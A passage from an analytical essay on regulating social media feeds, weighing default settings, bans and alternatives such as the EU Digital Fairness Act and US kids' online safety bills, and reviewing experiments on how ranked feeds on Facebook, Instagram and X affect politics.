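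Neither figure measures what would happen without recommendations. Some people who joined an extremist group through a suggestion would have found it anyway, and recommended videos may account for most of the reports simply because people watch so many of them. A more useful finding from the Mozilla study is that recommended videos were 40% more likely to be reported than videos people had searched for. If recommended videos had been reported at the same rate as searched ones, there would have been about 20% fewer reports in total. This estimate is rough, because people may be more tolerant of videos they searched for. According to the briefing itself, limited access to platforms' data has kept researchers from establishing what recommender systems cause.

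### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that people who leave the feature off suffer as much harm as people who turn it on, but the heaviest users may be the least likely to leave it off. Suppose a fifth of users bear 80% of the harm, and only 20% of them leave the feature off, compared with 70% of everyone else. The feature is still off for 60% of users, as in the table, but they account for only 30% of the harm. The default then removes 8% of the harm, half as much as before.

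The bias could also run the other way. People who look for an off switch may be the ones who know they have a problem. If the 5% who used it suffered 20% of the harm, the switch would remove about 5% of the total. A regulator should therefore find out who changes the setting as well as how many do.

People's feeds also affect each other. If most of an audience has a chronological feed, a post gains less from being provocative, so people with ranked feeds may see fewer provocative posts too. A teenager misses less by logging off if her friends' feeds have an end. A default that 60% of users keep could therefore achieve more than 60% of what a ban would, while an off switch that only 5% use would hardly change anyone else's incentives.

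The formula also measures only harm, but a law can take away benefits too. In the table, the ban removes 11 points more harm than the default, but it overrules the 40% of users who would have turned the feature back on. Whether that is acceptable depends on who bears the harm. If a woman knows that her feed wastes some of her evening and wants it anyway, that is a good reason to let her have it. Her consent is a much weaker reason if her feed makes politics worse for her neighbours. The case for a default is therefore stronger for self-control problems than for harm to others, provided that the people who struggle most don't turn the feature back on.

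### Could a weak law do damage?

A law that removes some harm can still be a mistake if it prevents a better law. Legislators have limited time, and after passing a law with "child safety" in its name, they may feel they have dealt with the problem. Survey experiments on climate policy have found such an effect. People who could choose a painless measure, such as enrolling households in green electricity by default, became less willing to support a carbon tax. Support recovered when researchers told people how little the painless measure would achieve, so advocates of a partial law have good reason to be frank about its likely effect.

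The US Congress considered a partial law in 2026. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act would give platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to prevent harms such as compulsive use. A House package called the KIDS Act left that duty out. The political reform group Issue One, in a *Vote Recommendation* on behalf of itself and more than 90 child safety organizations, urged members to vote against the package. Issue One also objected that the House text dropped a requirement to offer a chronological feed.

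The House passed its package anyway, but the stronger bill survived. Its sponsors, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Marsha Blackburn, promised not to "greenlight hollow reforms", according to IAPP's *US House passes the KIDS Act*. On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved their version (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). So one chamber's vote for a weak bill didn't end demand for a strong one, though that demand might not survive once a weak bill became law.

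A weak federal law can also block stronger state laws directly through preemption, which means that federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned a congressional committee that the preemption clause in earlier bills would probably leave children with less state protection than they already had, according to StateScoop. The harm removed, as the formula counts it, would then be negative.

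The House later softened the clause. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* describes the result as a "federal floor" on which states can build, since the act would override only state laws that conflict with it. Blumenthal still wanted no preemption at all, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). But a floor makes it much easier to defend a weak law as a first step. Stronger rules can build on earlier ones, as EPIC's model bill built on a law Vermont had passed the year before.

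The other main reply is that a weak law lends legitimacy to whatever it leaves alone. Szymielewicz (2026), who works at Panoptykon, sees this happening with the EU's off switch. *Reclaiming the Algorithm* reports that the feeds without profiling are usually chronological or filled with trending posts. Few people choose them, and many who do soon switch back because the experience is poor. Platforms can then claim that users prefer ranked feeds, when users have only rejected a bad alternative.

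In a YouGov poll published in 2024, however, 61% of adults in France, Germany and Ireland favoured ending profiling by default and 9% opposed it. The campaign People vs. Big Tech commissioned and published the poll, and respondents gave up nothing by saying yes. Still, what people say they want differs from what they select, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a preference from either.

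A company can also cite the law as proof that its product is acceptable. If infinite scroll is illegal for a 15-year-old, a platform may argue that legislators judged the feature safe for adults. Iorio thinks companies already create an "illusion of safety" with gestures such as protective settings that they leave off by default. A law that required only those settings would let companies comply by doing what they already do.

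Some of this risk depends on how legislators write the law. They can state that compliance is no defence in a lawsuit and require platforms to publish how many people change each setting. Fight for the Future's bill would require such figures for minors every quarter. If the figures showed that only 2% of teenagers had used an off switch, a platform would struggle to present the switch as a solution.

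## The case against heavy-handed regulation

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would, among other things, let users turn off features such as endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). An off switch is one of the mildest rules on offer, and Domínguez de Olazábal complained in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the Commission still expects users to do the work. Other critics thought the proposal already went too far.

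Some opponents of regulation doubt that feeds do much harm. Others accept the harm but think a ban would make feeds worse. Better evidence of harm might persuade the first group, but it wouldn't address the second group's objection.

### Doubts about the harm

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up category. ITIF (2026) points out that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, so nobody can diagnose it, and says the Commission had no clinical evidence that features like infinite scroll cause addiction. It argues that books and television would also fail a test based on "excessive" use. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt says algorithms have long made the internet usable, and that the idea that they are addictive "has no basis in reality" (*NetChoice Sues California Once Again*, 2024).

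"Addictive" is a poor choice of word for regulators, because it invites a medical argument they may lose. The arguments from self-control problems and from political harm to non-users don't depend on a diagnosis. A man who means to put his phone down at eleven but is still scrolling at one most nights has a problem, whether or not psychiatrists consider it a disorder. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), a policy brief in favour of an ambitious law, rests its case on users' autonomy and well-being rather than addiction, and argues that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that reward engagement.

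Bill Wirtz, a Luxembourgish writer who favours free markets, objects on grounds of consumer choice. In *Infinite scroll and auto-play unjustly under fire*, he compares a rule against infinite scroll to making IKEA shorten the walk through its stores, or making a nightclub play worse music so that people go home earlier. He argues that every business tries to keep its customers around, and that people who want a limit can set one in the app or stop using it.

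That is a decent argument against a ban but a weak one against requiring an off switch, which would only guarantee the kind of setting Wirtz says users already have. The IKEA comparison also leaves out the point of purchase, where a shopper has to decide whether the sofa is worth the money. A feed has no equivalent point at which users have to decide whether it is worth their time.

According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission's impact assessment estimates that the act could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 for each EU resident, from an act that also covers subscriptions, influencers and games. The estimate can't settle the argument with Wirtz or ITIF, because someone first has to decide which hours of scrolling count as lost.

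Some opponents have money at stake. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, found that the industry tried to weaken or stop the act, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. Early on, officials had considered turning addictive features off by default. But several of the best objections come from academics and digital rights groups who think today's feeds are bad.

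### Keller on regulating reach

Daphne Keller directs a programme on platform regulation at Stanford Law School and openly states that she was a senior lawyer at Google until 2015. In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), she accepts that platforms have caused real damage by promoting harmful posts. She examines a popular solution: let people post what they like, but hold the platform responsible for what it "amplifies", meaning what it shows to more people than would otherwise have seen it.

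A law could make platforms liable for amplifying illegal posts. Keller asks why, if platforms can reliably identify those posts, the law shouldn't require them to delete them instead. If they can't, they will protect themselves by demoting anything that looks risky, including a great deal of lawful speech. Copyright law already creates a similar incentive to suppress lawful posts. Ecuador's government sent bogus copyright notices to American platforms to get critical journalism and videos of police brutality taken down. Demotion would be harder to detect than deletion, because the post is still there and its author only knows that fewer people saw it.

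A law against amplifying harmful but legal posts has the same problem, and someone also has to define "harmful". That leaves rules that ignore content altogether. A ban on ranked feeds is such a rule, but Keller considers it extreme. (In American law, she argues, limits on reach face much the same test as limits on speech.)

Keller also suspects that critics blame advertising too much. In the 1990s people forwarded dubious political emails to their relatives without any company encouraging them, and when she wrote, falsehoods were spreading on WhatsApp without ads or a ranked feed. People also pay for gossip magazines. If she is right, a chronological feed would still contain plenty of junk because users would keep sharing it. This is a good reason to expect less from a ban, but ranking could still make junk spread much further than it would otherwise.

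### Spam and abuse

A chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most. If someone follows 40 friends who each post once a day and one shop that posts 40 times a day, half of their feed comes from the shop. A ranked feed can correct for this, as X does by lowering the score of each additional post by the same author.

Moehring and colleagues give this as one reason to reject laws that require chronological feeds. They also cite studies in which these feeds increased the share of abusive, political or untrustworthy posts that people saw. The R Street Institute also credits ranking with making platforms safer and more efficient.

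Ranking also lets a platform show a bad post to fewer people without deleting it. When Facebook demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false, views of those posts fell by 80% on average, according to Keller. YouTube reported that changes to its recommendations cut the time Americans spent on "borderline" videos by 70%. These are the companies' own figures, but even if the true effects were half as large, a law that took this tool away would push platforms towards deleting more content.

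A well-drafted ban could avoid much of this. It could forbid ordering posts by predicted response but still allow spam filters, and let platforms limit each account to three posts a day or fold the shop's 40 posts into a single line. Users can also unfollow the shop. And ranking had itself promoted some of the material it now demotes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it.

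There is evidence that a chronological feed changes the mix of posts, partly for the worse. If a law required such feeds, businesses and activists would have a clear incentive to flood them, though the prediction that they would do so rests only on reasoning. A daily limit on posts per account would remove most of that incentive.

### New creators and small businesses

A baker who has just opened a shop and an Instagram account might have 12 followers. A ranked feed may show her first video to a few hundred strangers and, if they watch it to the end, to a few thousand more. If feeds were limited to accounts people already follow, the video would reach only those 12 followers and anyone they shared it with.

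Even supporters of a ban on algorithmic feeds concede that some services couldn't survive it. The economist Daron Acemoglu wants social media to go back to "the Myspace day", before such feeds. According to PPC Land's *Acemoglu says removing algorithmic feeds would break TikTok's business*, he thinks Facebook would still work, with posts from friends, neighbours and trusted news sources, but TikTok would not.

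Milder limits can also favour people who already have an audience. Keller considers a rule that no account may gain more than 10% new followers in a day. An account with a million followers could add 100,000 on the first day, while one with 100 could add 10 and would need more than three months at the maximum rate to reach a million. She worries most about sudden news. A limit on how fast posts spread would have slowed the videos of the deaths of Philando Castile and George Floyd, which came from people with very few followers.

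A ban on recommendations would take attention away from newcomers, but some of that attention would go to accounts that people have chosen to follow. Someone who looks at 200 posts in an evening sees one fewer from a friend for every one from a stranger. People could still find newcomers through search, reposts and links from other sites. If recommendations were instead off by default, viewers who like finding strangers could turn them back on, and newcomers would lose only the viewers who didn't.

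She could also pay for advertising. If the law closed off free discovery, advertising would become more valuable to small businesses, and the platform sells it. A chain of 300 bakeries can afford it more easily than she can. Supporters of a ban ought to worry about this, since it would make large platforms richer at the expense of people with little money. Keller's case rests on the mechanism alone, so data would be needed to show how much reach small accounts would lose. The loss would surely be large on TikTok but might be slight on a network of friends.

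### What a definition would catch

The software that orders an Instagram feed does much the same job as the software behind Google's results, Spotify's playlists and an online shop's suggestions, so a law against "algorithms that select content" would cover all of them. Keller's definition of amplification includes search results within Wikipedia, and she admits that the concept's boundaries are unclear. A requirement to list content chronologically would be absurd for some of these services. Netflix, for example, would have to list its films by the date it acquired them.

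Legislators can try to target algorithms that use personal data. The Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a bill in the US Congress, defined an algorithm as "opaque" if it used a user's history, location and engagement, and would have required large platforms to also offer an "input-transparent" version. Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* calls the approach reductive and relays a complaint that the bill didn't require a chronological option. Taken literally, a test based on personal data would also cover a list of nearby pharmacies, because it uses the user's location.

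The Digital Fairness Act is deliberately broad. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the act's title a misnomer because it would replace the EU's general rules on unfair commercial practices and so cover both online and offline trade with consumers. This breadth would also help anyone trying to regulate feeds through consumer law. The act states that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", so a person who loses an evening to a free app could more easily show that consumer law applies.

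Drafters can narrow a law by naming the product it covers. A law could cover the main feed on services where users supply most of the posts, and exempt search. Keller separates features that answer a request, such as search, from those that push content at people who didn't ask for it, although she thinks the two increasingly blend. Some bills have overreached, such as the Massachusetts text that covered Wikipedia, but Fight for the Future's size thresholds dealt with that problem. The risk of overreach is therefore more a reason to draft carefully than to give up on regulation.

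### Compliance costs and size thresholds

Some compliance costs are the same for small and large companies. If lawyers, audits and engineering cost €5 million a year, a platform with 500 million users pays one cent per user and a platform with a million users pays €5. Keller suspects that the biggest companies may therefore quietly prefer expensive rules about content, since they already employ many moderators and their smaller rivals don't.

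The Digital Fairness Act contains nearly twenty new obligations, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Companies would have 12 months to comply once it enters into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) considers short for a law that requires redesign across the entire consumer internet. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026), from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, contrasts the new duties with the Commission's promise to cut red tape.

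The burden of regulation on smaller platforms depends on the rule. Replacing infinite scroll with a "show more" button costs almost nothing. A chronological feed is much cheaper to build than a ranked one, and because good recommendations need data that only large platforms have, a ban on ranked feeds that covered every platform could even help newcomers. The large fixed costs come from risk assessments, audits and disclosure. This is a problem for people who oppose bans and favour subtler regulation, since subtler regulation tends to need more paperwork.

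Regulations usually spare small firms by setting a size threshold, which gives firms just below it a reason not to grow. Suppose a service makes a profit of €10 a year on each user, and the duties begin at 45 million users. If the duties cost €20 million a year, the service's profit falls when it crosses the threshold and recovers once it reaches 47 million users. If the law instead takes away its ranked feed and profit per user drops to €8, the service needs more than 56 million users to earn what it did before. Its owner might well decide to stay at 44 million, or to sell to a company already over the threshold.

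A ban that applies only to services above a certain size would therefore distort growth far more than a disclosure rule with the same threshold. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing duties in over several years, and few services are near the threshold at any one time. The arguments on both sides rest on reasoning about incentives.

### Age checks

A law that strictly forbids ranked feeds for minors also affects adults, because platforms have to check everyone's age. They must ask adults for an identity document or a face scan, or guess their age from their behaviour. Adults who refuse may get the children's version or no access at all. Techdirt reports that NetChoice, a trade association, sued California over its 2024 law on "addictive" feeds for minors, arguing that the state was also impairing adults' access to lawful speech.

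The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes age verification mandates on privacy grounds in its 2026 recommendations for the Digital Fairness Act. EFF's *Digital Fairness in the EU* describes the mandates as "surface-level fixes" that rely on more surveillance and offer a false sense of protection. EFF argues that many harms to children begin with the collection of their data, so making companies collect more of it is the wrong approach. It would limit the use of data by default for everyone.

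A law can avoid requiring age checks for everyone by applying only when the company already knows the user's age. The Digital Fairness Act does this for advertising based on profiling. Its ban protects minors where the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is one, and traders need not process extra data to find out. The Commission left age checks to a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act, which is unrelated to the American package of the same name. Relying on what companies already know weakens protection, because a company that avoids learning its users' ages has fewer duties.

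The other way to avoid age checks is to apply the same rules to everyone. A ban on endless feeds for all users wouldn't require anyone to prove their age. Neither would a rule that every feed start without profiling, provided minors may turn it on. The privacy objection is usually raised against regulation in general, but it applies to rules only for minors, which are the narrowest and most popular kind, and gives some support to broader ones.

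Strict rules for minors almost necessarily lead to age checks on adults, since platforms have to tell the two apart. EFF's argument about how much privacy adults would lose rests on principle, and the loss depends on the type of check. A check that tells the platform only that a user is over 18 reveals much less than a passport scan stored on a company's server, where it could be stolen.

### Government control of the feed

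A government allowed to forbid one way of ordering posts might later demand another. *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech* (Keller, 2025) describes attempts by politicians of both American parties to set rules for lawful speech online. Texas passed a law under which a platform could remove racist posts only if it also removed anti-racist ones. Florida restricted how platforms could moderate posts about political candidates. A 2021 bill in Congress would have exposed platforms to lawsuits over "medical misinformation" and let the health secretary define the term, a power that would have passed to Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by the time Keller wrote.

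The book *Killing the Messenger* (2025) argues that laws like those of Texas and Florida would fill feeds with pornography, hate speech and terrorist propaganda, because platforms could no longer treat such posts differently from others. Courts have so far blocked much of this legislation. Europe has its own versions. Keller mentions a German draft law that would have required platforms to promote diverse voices, while the European Commission wanted them to promote authoritative voices, which may not be the same ones.

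Supporters of a design rule can answer that a page break favours no one, and that a neutral ban might leave governments with less influence over what people read. Governments can already put pressure on companies that rank feeds. Keller gives the example of Facebook and Instagram, which tightened their rules on Covid misinformation under President Biden. After the re-election of President Trump, who had threatened to put Zuckerberg in jail, Meta announced policies closer to Trump's. A government that wants to bury a story can pressure the handful of people who control the ranking, and users may never notice. With a chronological feed, it would have to get the posts deleted, which is harder to hide.

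Some evidence that neutral rules could lead to partisan ones comes from state bills that Moehring and colleagues describe. These bills would stop platforms from using algorithms to "disfavor" certain content and would also let users opt out in favour of a chronological feed, so the two ideas do attract some of the same legislators. Texas and Florida are weaker examples, because both states tried to control moderation without first banning ranked feeds.

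The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission add to the list of forbidden interface designs by delegated act, a procedure that doesn't require a new law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this because designs change quickly, and want the power to extend to the whole list of banned practices. That is a sensible way to keep up with companies that replace one trick with another, but future Commissions would also hold the power, and people who trust today's Commission may not trust a later one. A short, closed list of features would reduce this risk but be easier for platforms to get around.

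### Alternatives to a ban

Keller prefers privacy and competition law. Privacy rules could let people decide which of their actions a platform may learn from, so someone could exclude whatever they clicked on after midnight. Competition rules could force large platforms to share posts and data with outside companies that offer their own rankings. Users might pick their church's ranking, or Fox News's, or stay with Facebook's. She admits this would be very complicated, and that it doesn't help if the worry is what *other people* will choose. So her remedies suit self-control problems much better than political ones.

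EFF wants much the same combination. It would ban dark patterns (interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices) but without "design mandates", and it never mentions infinite scroll. It would stop companies from charging people extra for privacy, make them respect browser signals that automatically refuse tracking, and let people use a service through third-party apps. But EFF contributed to the paper by Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat, who want companies to turn off, by default, features that reward time spent, so it may not oppose every mandate.

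The most detailed alternative is *Better Feeds*, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, commissioned from academics, advocates and people with industry experience. Moehring and colleagues reject both compulsory chronological feeds and blanket bans on personalization. They think the problem is what the software is designed to achieve. A feed can be personalized to show posts in the reader's own language, or posts she would later call worthwhile, without being designed to maximize her clicks.

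The proposal aims for "long-term value to users", meaning what people want when they stop to think about it. It borrows the example of a party guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips while hoping to eat less junk. The host takes the empty bowl as a request for more and refills it. A platform that counts clicks can make the same mistake. The proposal would therefore require every platform to offer at least one feed based on settings, surveys and other deliberate signals. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025), a shorter statement of the case, gives a rough test of failure, which is whether large numbers of users regret their time on the platform or report losing control.

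The group wrote its main proposals with the US constitution in mind, so American adults would get this better feed only if they chose to switch off the usual one. Elsewhere, the group would make the better feed the default for everyone. This difference is large, because the group itself says defaults always have much more effect than settings people must find. The stricter American rule for minors also raises the problem of age checks.

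The disclosure rules would require platforms to reveal their inputs and weights, and also how they judge the teams that build the feed. If a team's bonuses depend on minutes watched, it hardly matters what the company says about well-being. Auditors would check the disclosed targets, because a company could easily publish one set and use another. Platforms would report only which quarter of the range each weight falls into, which makes it harder for them to claim that the weights are trade secrets.

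The third proposal is a year-long experiment, called a holdout, in which a platform freezes its design for one group of users while others receive updates. The platform would publish how many people in each group still used the service, how satisfied they were, and how they fared on measures such as well-being. Companies often test a change for only days or weeks, which favours changes with immediate benefits. A feed that people like better may reduce use in the first month but increase it by the twelfth, and a company relying on short tests would drop it before seeing the increase. Auditors matter here too, because a platform could let the frozen version decay and then report that the new one performed much better.

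This is a good idea that would produce evidence outsiders badly need, but it has gaps. The platform would choose most of the measures, and one of the required ones, whether people keep coming back, would also improve if the product became more habit-forming. Surveys would have to detect that. The comparison would mostly miss harm to politics, because people in the frozen group live in the same country as everyone else and read posts by people whose feeds have changed.

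The frozen group would also still have last year's ranked, endless feed. Comparing that group with users on this year's feed would show whether the updates helped, but not whether people would be better off without ranking. To learn that, a platform would need to keep some users on an unranked feed for a year or more. This is feasible, since Twitter withheld personalized feeds from a group of its users for years and published some of the results.

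## Do ranked feeds damage politics?

Researchers have tested whether ranked feeds misinform voters or make them more hostile to the other side by changing the feeds of randomly chosen participants and then asking all participants the same political questions. The standard measure of hostility is affective polarization, the difference between how warmly people rate their own political side and the other side on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

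Many of the results are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the exact middle of the population past about 4% of other people. Most of the political effects in these experiments are about that size or smaller. The experiments changed which posts people saw and in what order, but none of them removed infinite scroll.

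### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta staff ran the biggest test of a chronological feed during the 2020 US presidential election, as part of a set of experiments. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranked feed.

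The chronological feed was less absorbing. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. So the change cut their time by about a fifth. Some of it went to other apps. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, puts the increase over the whole study at about 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube. (Iyer also says the chronological group spent 73% less time on Facebook and Instagram, but that seems to be a misreading of the ranked group's figure.)

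The mix of posts on Facebook changed a lot, partly for the worse. Posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from about 2.6% of the feed to 4.4%, and political posts rose by 15%. Uncivil posts fell by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%. On Instagram the changes were smaller, and uncivil posts didn't fall.

The two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, how far apart their views on issues were, what they knew about the election or whether they voted.

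The study found "no measurable effect" even though it was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in four decades, so the study would probably have detected the change if the chronological feed had undone much more than one year's growth. This puts a tight limit on what a few weeks without ranking can do for one person, but a much looser limit on what a decade of ranked feeds has done to a country.

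There are other reasons to doubt that feeds explain most of the rise in polarization, though. The rise began more than twenty years before Facebook existed, and between 1996 and 2012 polarization grew most among the Americans least likely to use the internet.

Companion experiments changed the feed in other ways. One removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds, which cut the political news they saw by more than half. Another reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports a trial that removed political ads for six weeks. Again, none of these trials changed political attitudes, although people who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news.

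*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a later paper from the same project, reports an experiment in which users saw about 70% fewer posts from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Again, there were no measurable effects on the outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. Opponents of chronological feeds often object that they contain more of these posts. If removing most of them has no detectable effect on the average user, raising their share of the feed by a couple of percentage points probably has little effect either. The average may hide a problem, though, because the paper also found that a small share of users saw most of these posts.

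Meta's role in the research has drawn criticism. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that 12 of that paper's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees and all the participants were volunteers. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the project from outside, called the arrangement "independence by permission". According to Iyer, he also judged the studies rigorous and transparent, and thought Meta influenced them mainly by setting the agenda.

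### Meta's emergency changes

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, published a year after the first results, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out a more serious problem. During the experiment, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Meta meant the changes to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Because of these changes, participants with the "normal" ranked feed didn't have a normal feed for much of the study.

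Bagchi and colleagues analyzed a separate set of Facebook data on news links and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The ranked feed therefore probably showed less untrustworthy news than usual, which made the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

As a rough correction, if the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy posts by 24% throughout the study, its usual share would have been about 3.4% instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed's 4.4% would then be 28% higher instead of 69% higher. The true correction could be smaller or larger, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the changes covered only part of the study. A surge of false stories after the election could also have hidden some of the changes' effect.

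The same problem affects the results on attitudes. If Meta's ranked feed was calmer than usual, comparing it with a chronological feed would understate the ordinary ranked feed's effects. Outsiders can't correct for this because Meta hasn't disclosed when most of the changes took effect. A company that knows researchers are studying its feed could also deliberately improve it during the study, although Bagchi and colleagues don't accuse Meta of doing this.

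Their findings also complicate the case for banning ranking, since Meta used its recommender system to reduce the reach of untrustworthy news. It then reversed the changes, and some employees said it did so for growth.

### X in 2023

Experiments on a real platform usually need the company's help, which companies rarely give (Tucker and Allen 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). In 2023, X's users could choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help by paying people to use one or the other.

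Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did this with active US users recruited through the polling company YouGov. The study lasted about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. At the start, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, whatever they had used before. They could therefore measure the effects of switching ranking on as well as off, whereas the Meta study had tested only switching it off.

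The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| After seven weeks | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
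| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off moved them 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test of switching ranking off drew on about 3,800 people who had started on the ranked feed, while the test of switching it on drew on only 1,200 who had started on the chronological one, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference.

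Neither change altered affective polarization, party identification or life satisfaction. So this experiment, like Meta's, doesn't support the claim that ranking makes people hate their opponents. It does suggest that ranking can, in under two months, change what people think about a war or a prosecution.

Whether that counts as damage depends on more than the direction of the change. A conservative might see it as a correction to years of liberal news. But people of any party have reason to worry if the owner of one large platform can shift opinion by adjusting a formula that voters can't see. The effect also seems to have come almost entirely from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved. If so, ranking pushed the two parties' opinions further apart without making them like each other less. (The sample was too small to be sure of this.)

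#### Why switching it off did so little

Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension to see what the ranked feed was promoting, and several hundred did. The extension recorded the first 100 posts in each participant's ranked and chronological feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had about five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the ranked feed, while liberal posts were only 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts by news organizations were 58% less common.

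People who began seeing these posts also began following the accounts that posted them, especially conservative activists. By the end of the study, their feeds would have looked different even with ranking switched off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

This would explain the asymmetry. Switching ranking on introduces people to new accounts, which many people then follow. Switching it off later removes the recommendations but not the follows, so activists a user found through For You still appear in the chronological feed. This could also help explain why Meta's experiment found no effect, since its participants had used ranked feeds for years before the researchers removed them.

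Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the two groups of users differed. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than the rest, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the asymmetry remained, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. The ranked feed was also the default, so most of these people had presumably seen it before they turned it off. That fits a little awkwardly with the idea that first exposure has the lasting effect. Perhaps the ranking they returned to in 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, was different from the one they had left, though Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Musk.

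If the follow lists are the explanation, a ban that came after years of ranked feeds would change little at first. Users would keep the lists that recommendations had helped to shape, and the chronological feed would show them posts from everyone on those lists. The ban would make more difference to people who joined later, and to existing users as they gradually followed and unfollowed accounts. Seven weeks is too short to show how long that would take. A law that ended ranked feeds but still let the platform suggest accounts to follow would leave part of the mechanism in place.

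The results apply to one platform at one time, about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. Most participants self-reported whether they had stuck to their assigned feed, and 85% said they mostly or always had. Participants used X at least several times a month, and Gauthier and colleagues expect smaller effects on occasional users. A ranked feed that promoted both sides equally, or the left, could have had quite different effects.

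### Better ranking or no ranking?

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including the amounts of junk, insults and news. Some researchers have instead kept the ranking and changed which kinds of posts it ranks higher.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and a ranking by what users said they wanted to see. Compared with the chronological feed, Twitter's ranking showed posts that were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). These were reactions to particular posts, so they don't contradict the experiments that found no lasting change in affective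 polarization.

People rated the posts that Twitter's ranking chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. A feed ranked by what people said they wanted contained less hostility than Twitter's, but most of the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, so ranking by stated preferences might just spare people criticism of their own party.

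A more direct approach is to have software identify hostile posts and move them down the feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tried this on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their For You feeds without X's involvement. A large language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of the average feed.

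After three days of normal use, the extension moved the hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Seven days later, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-point scale than people whose feeds had stayed the same. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues point out that each change equals about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the survey afterwards showed no change in either.

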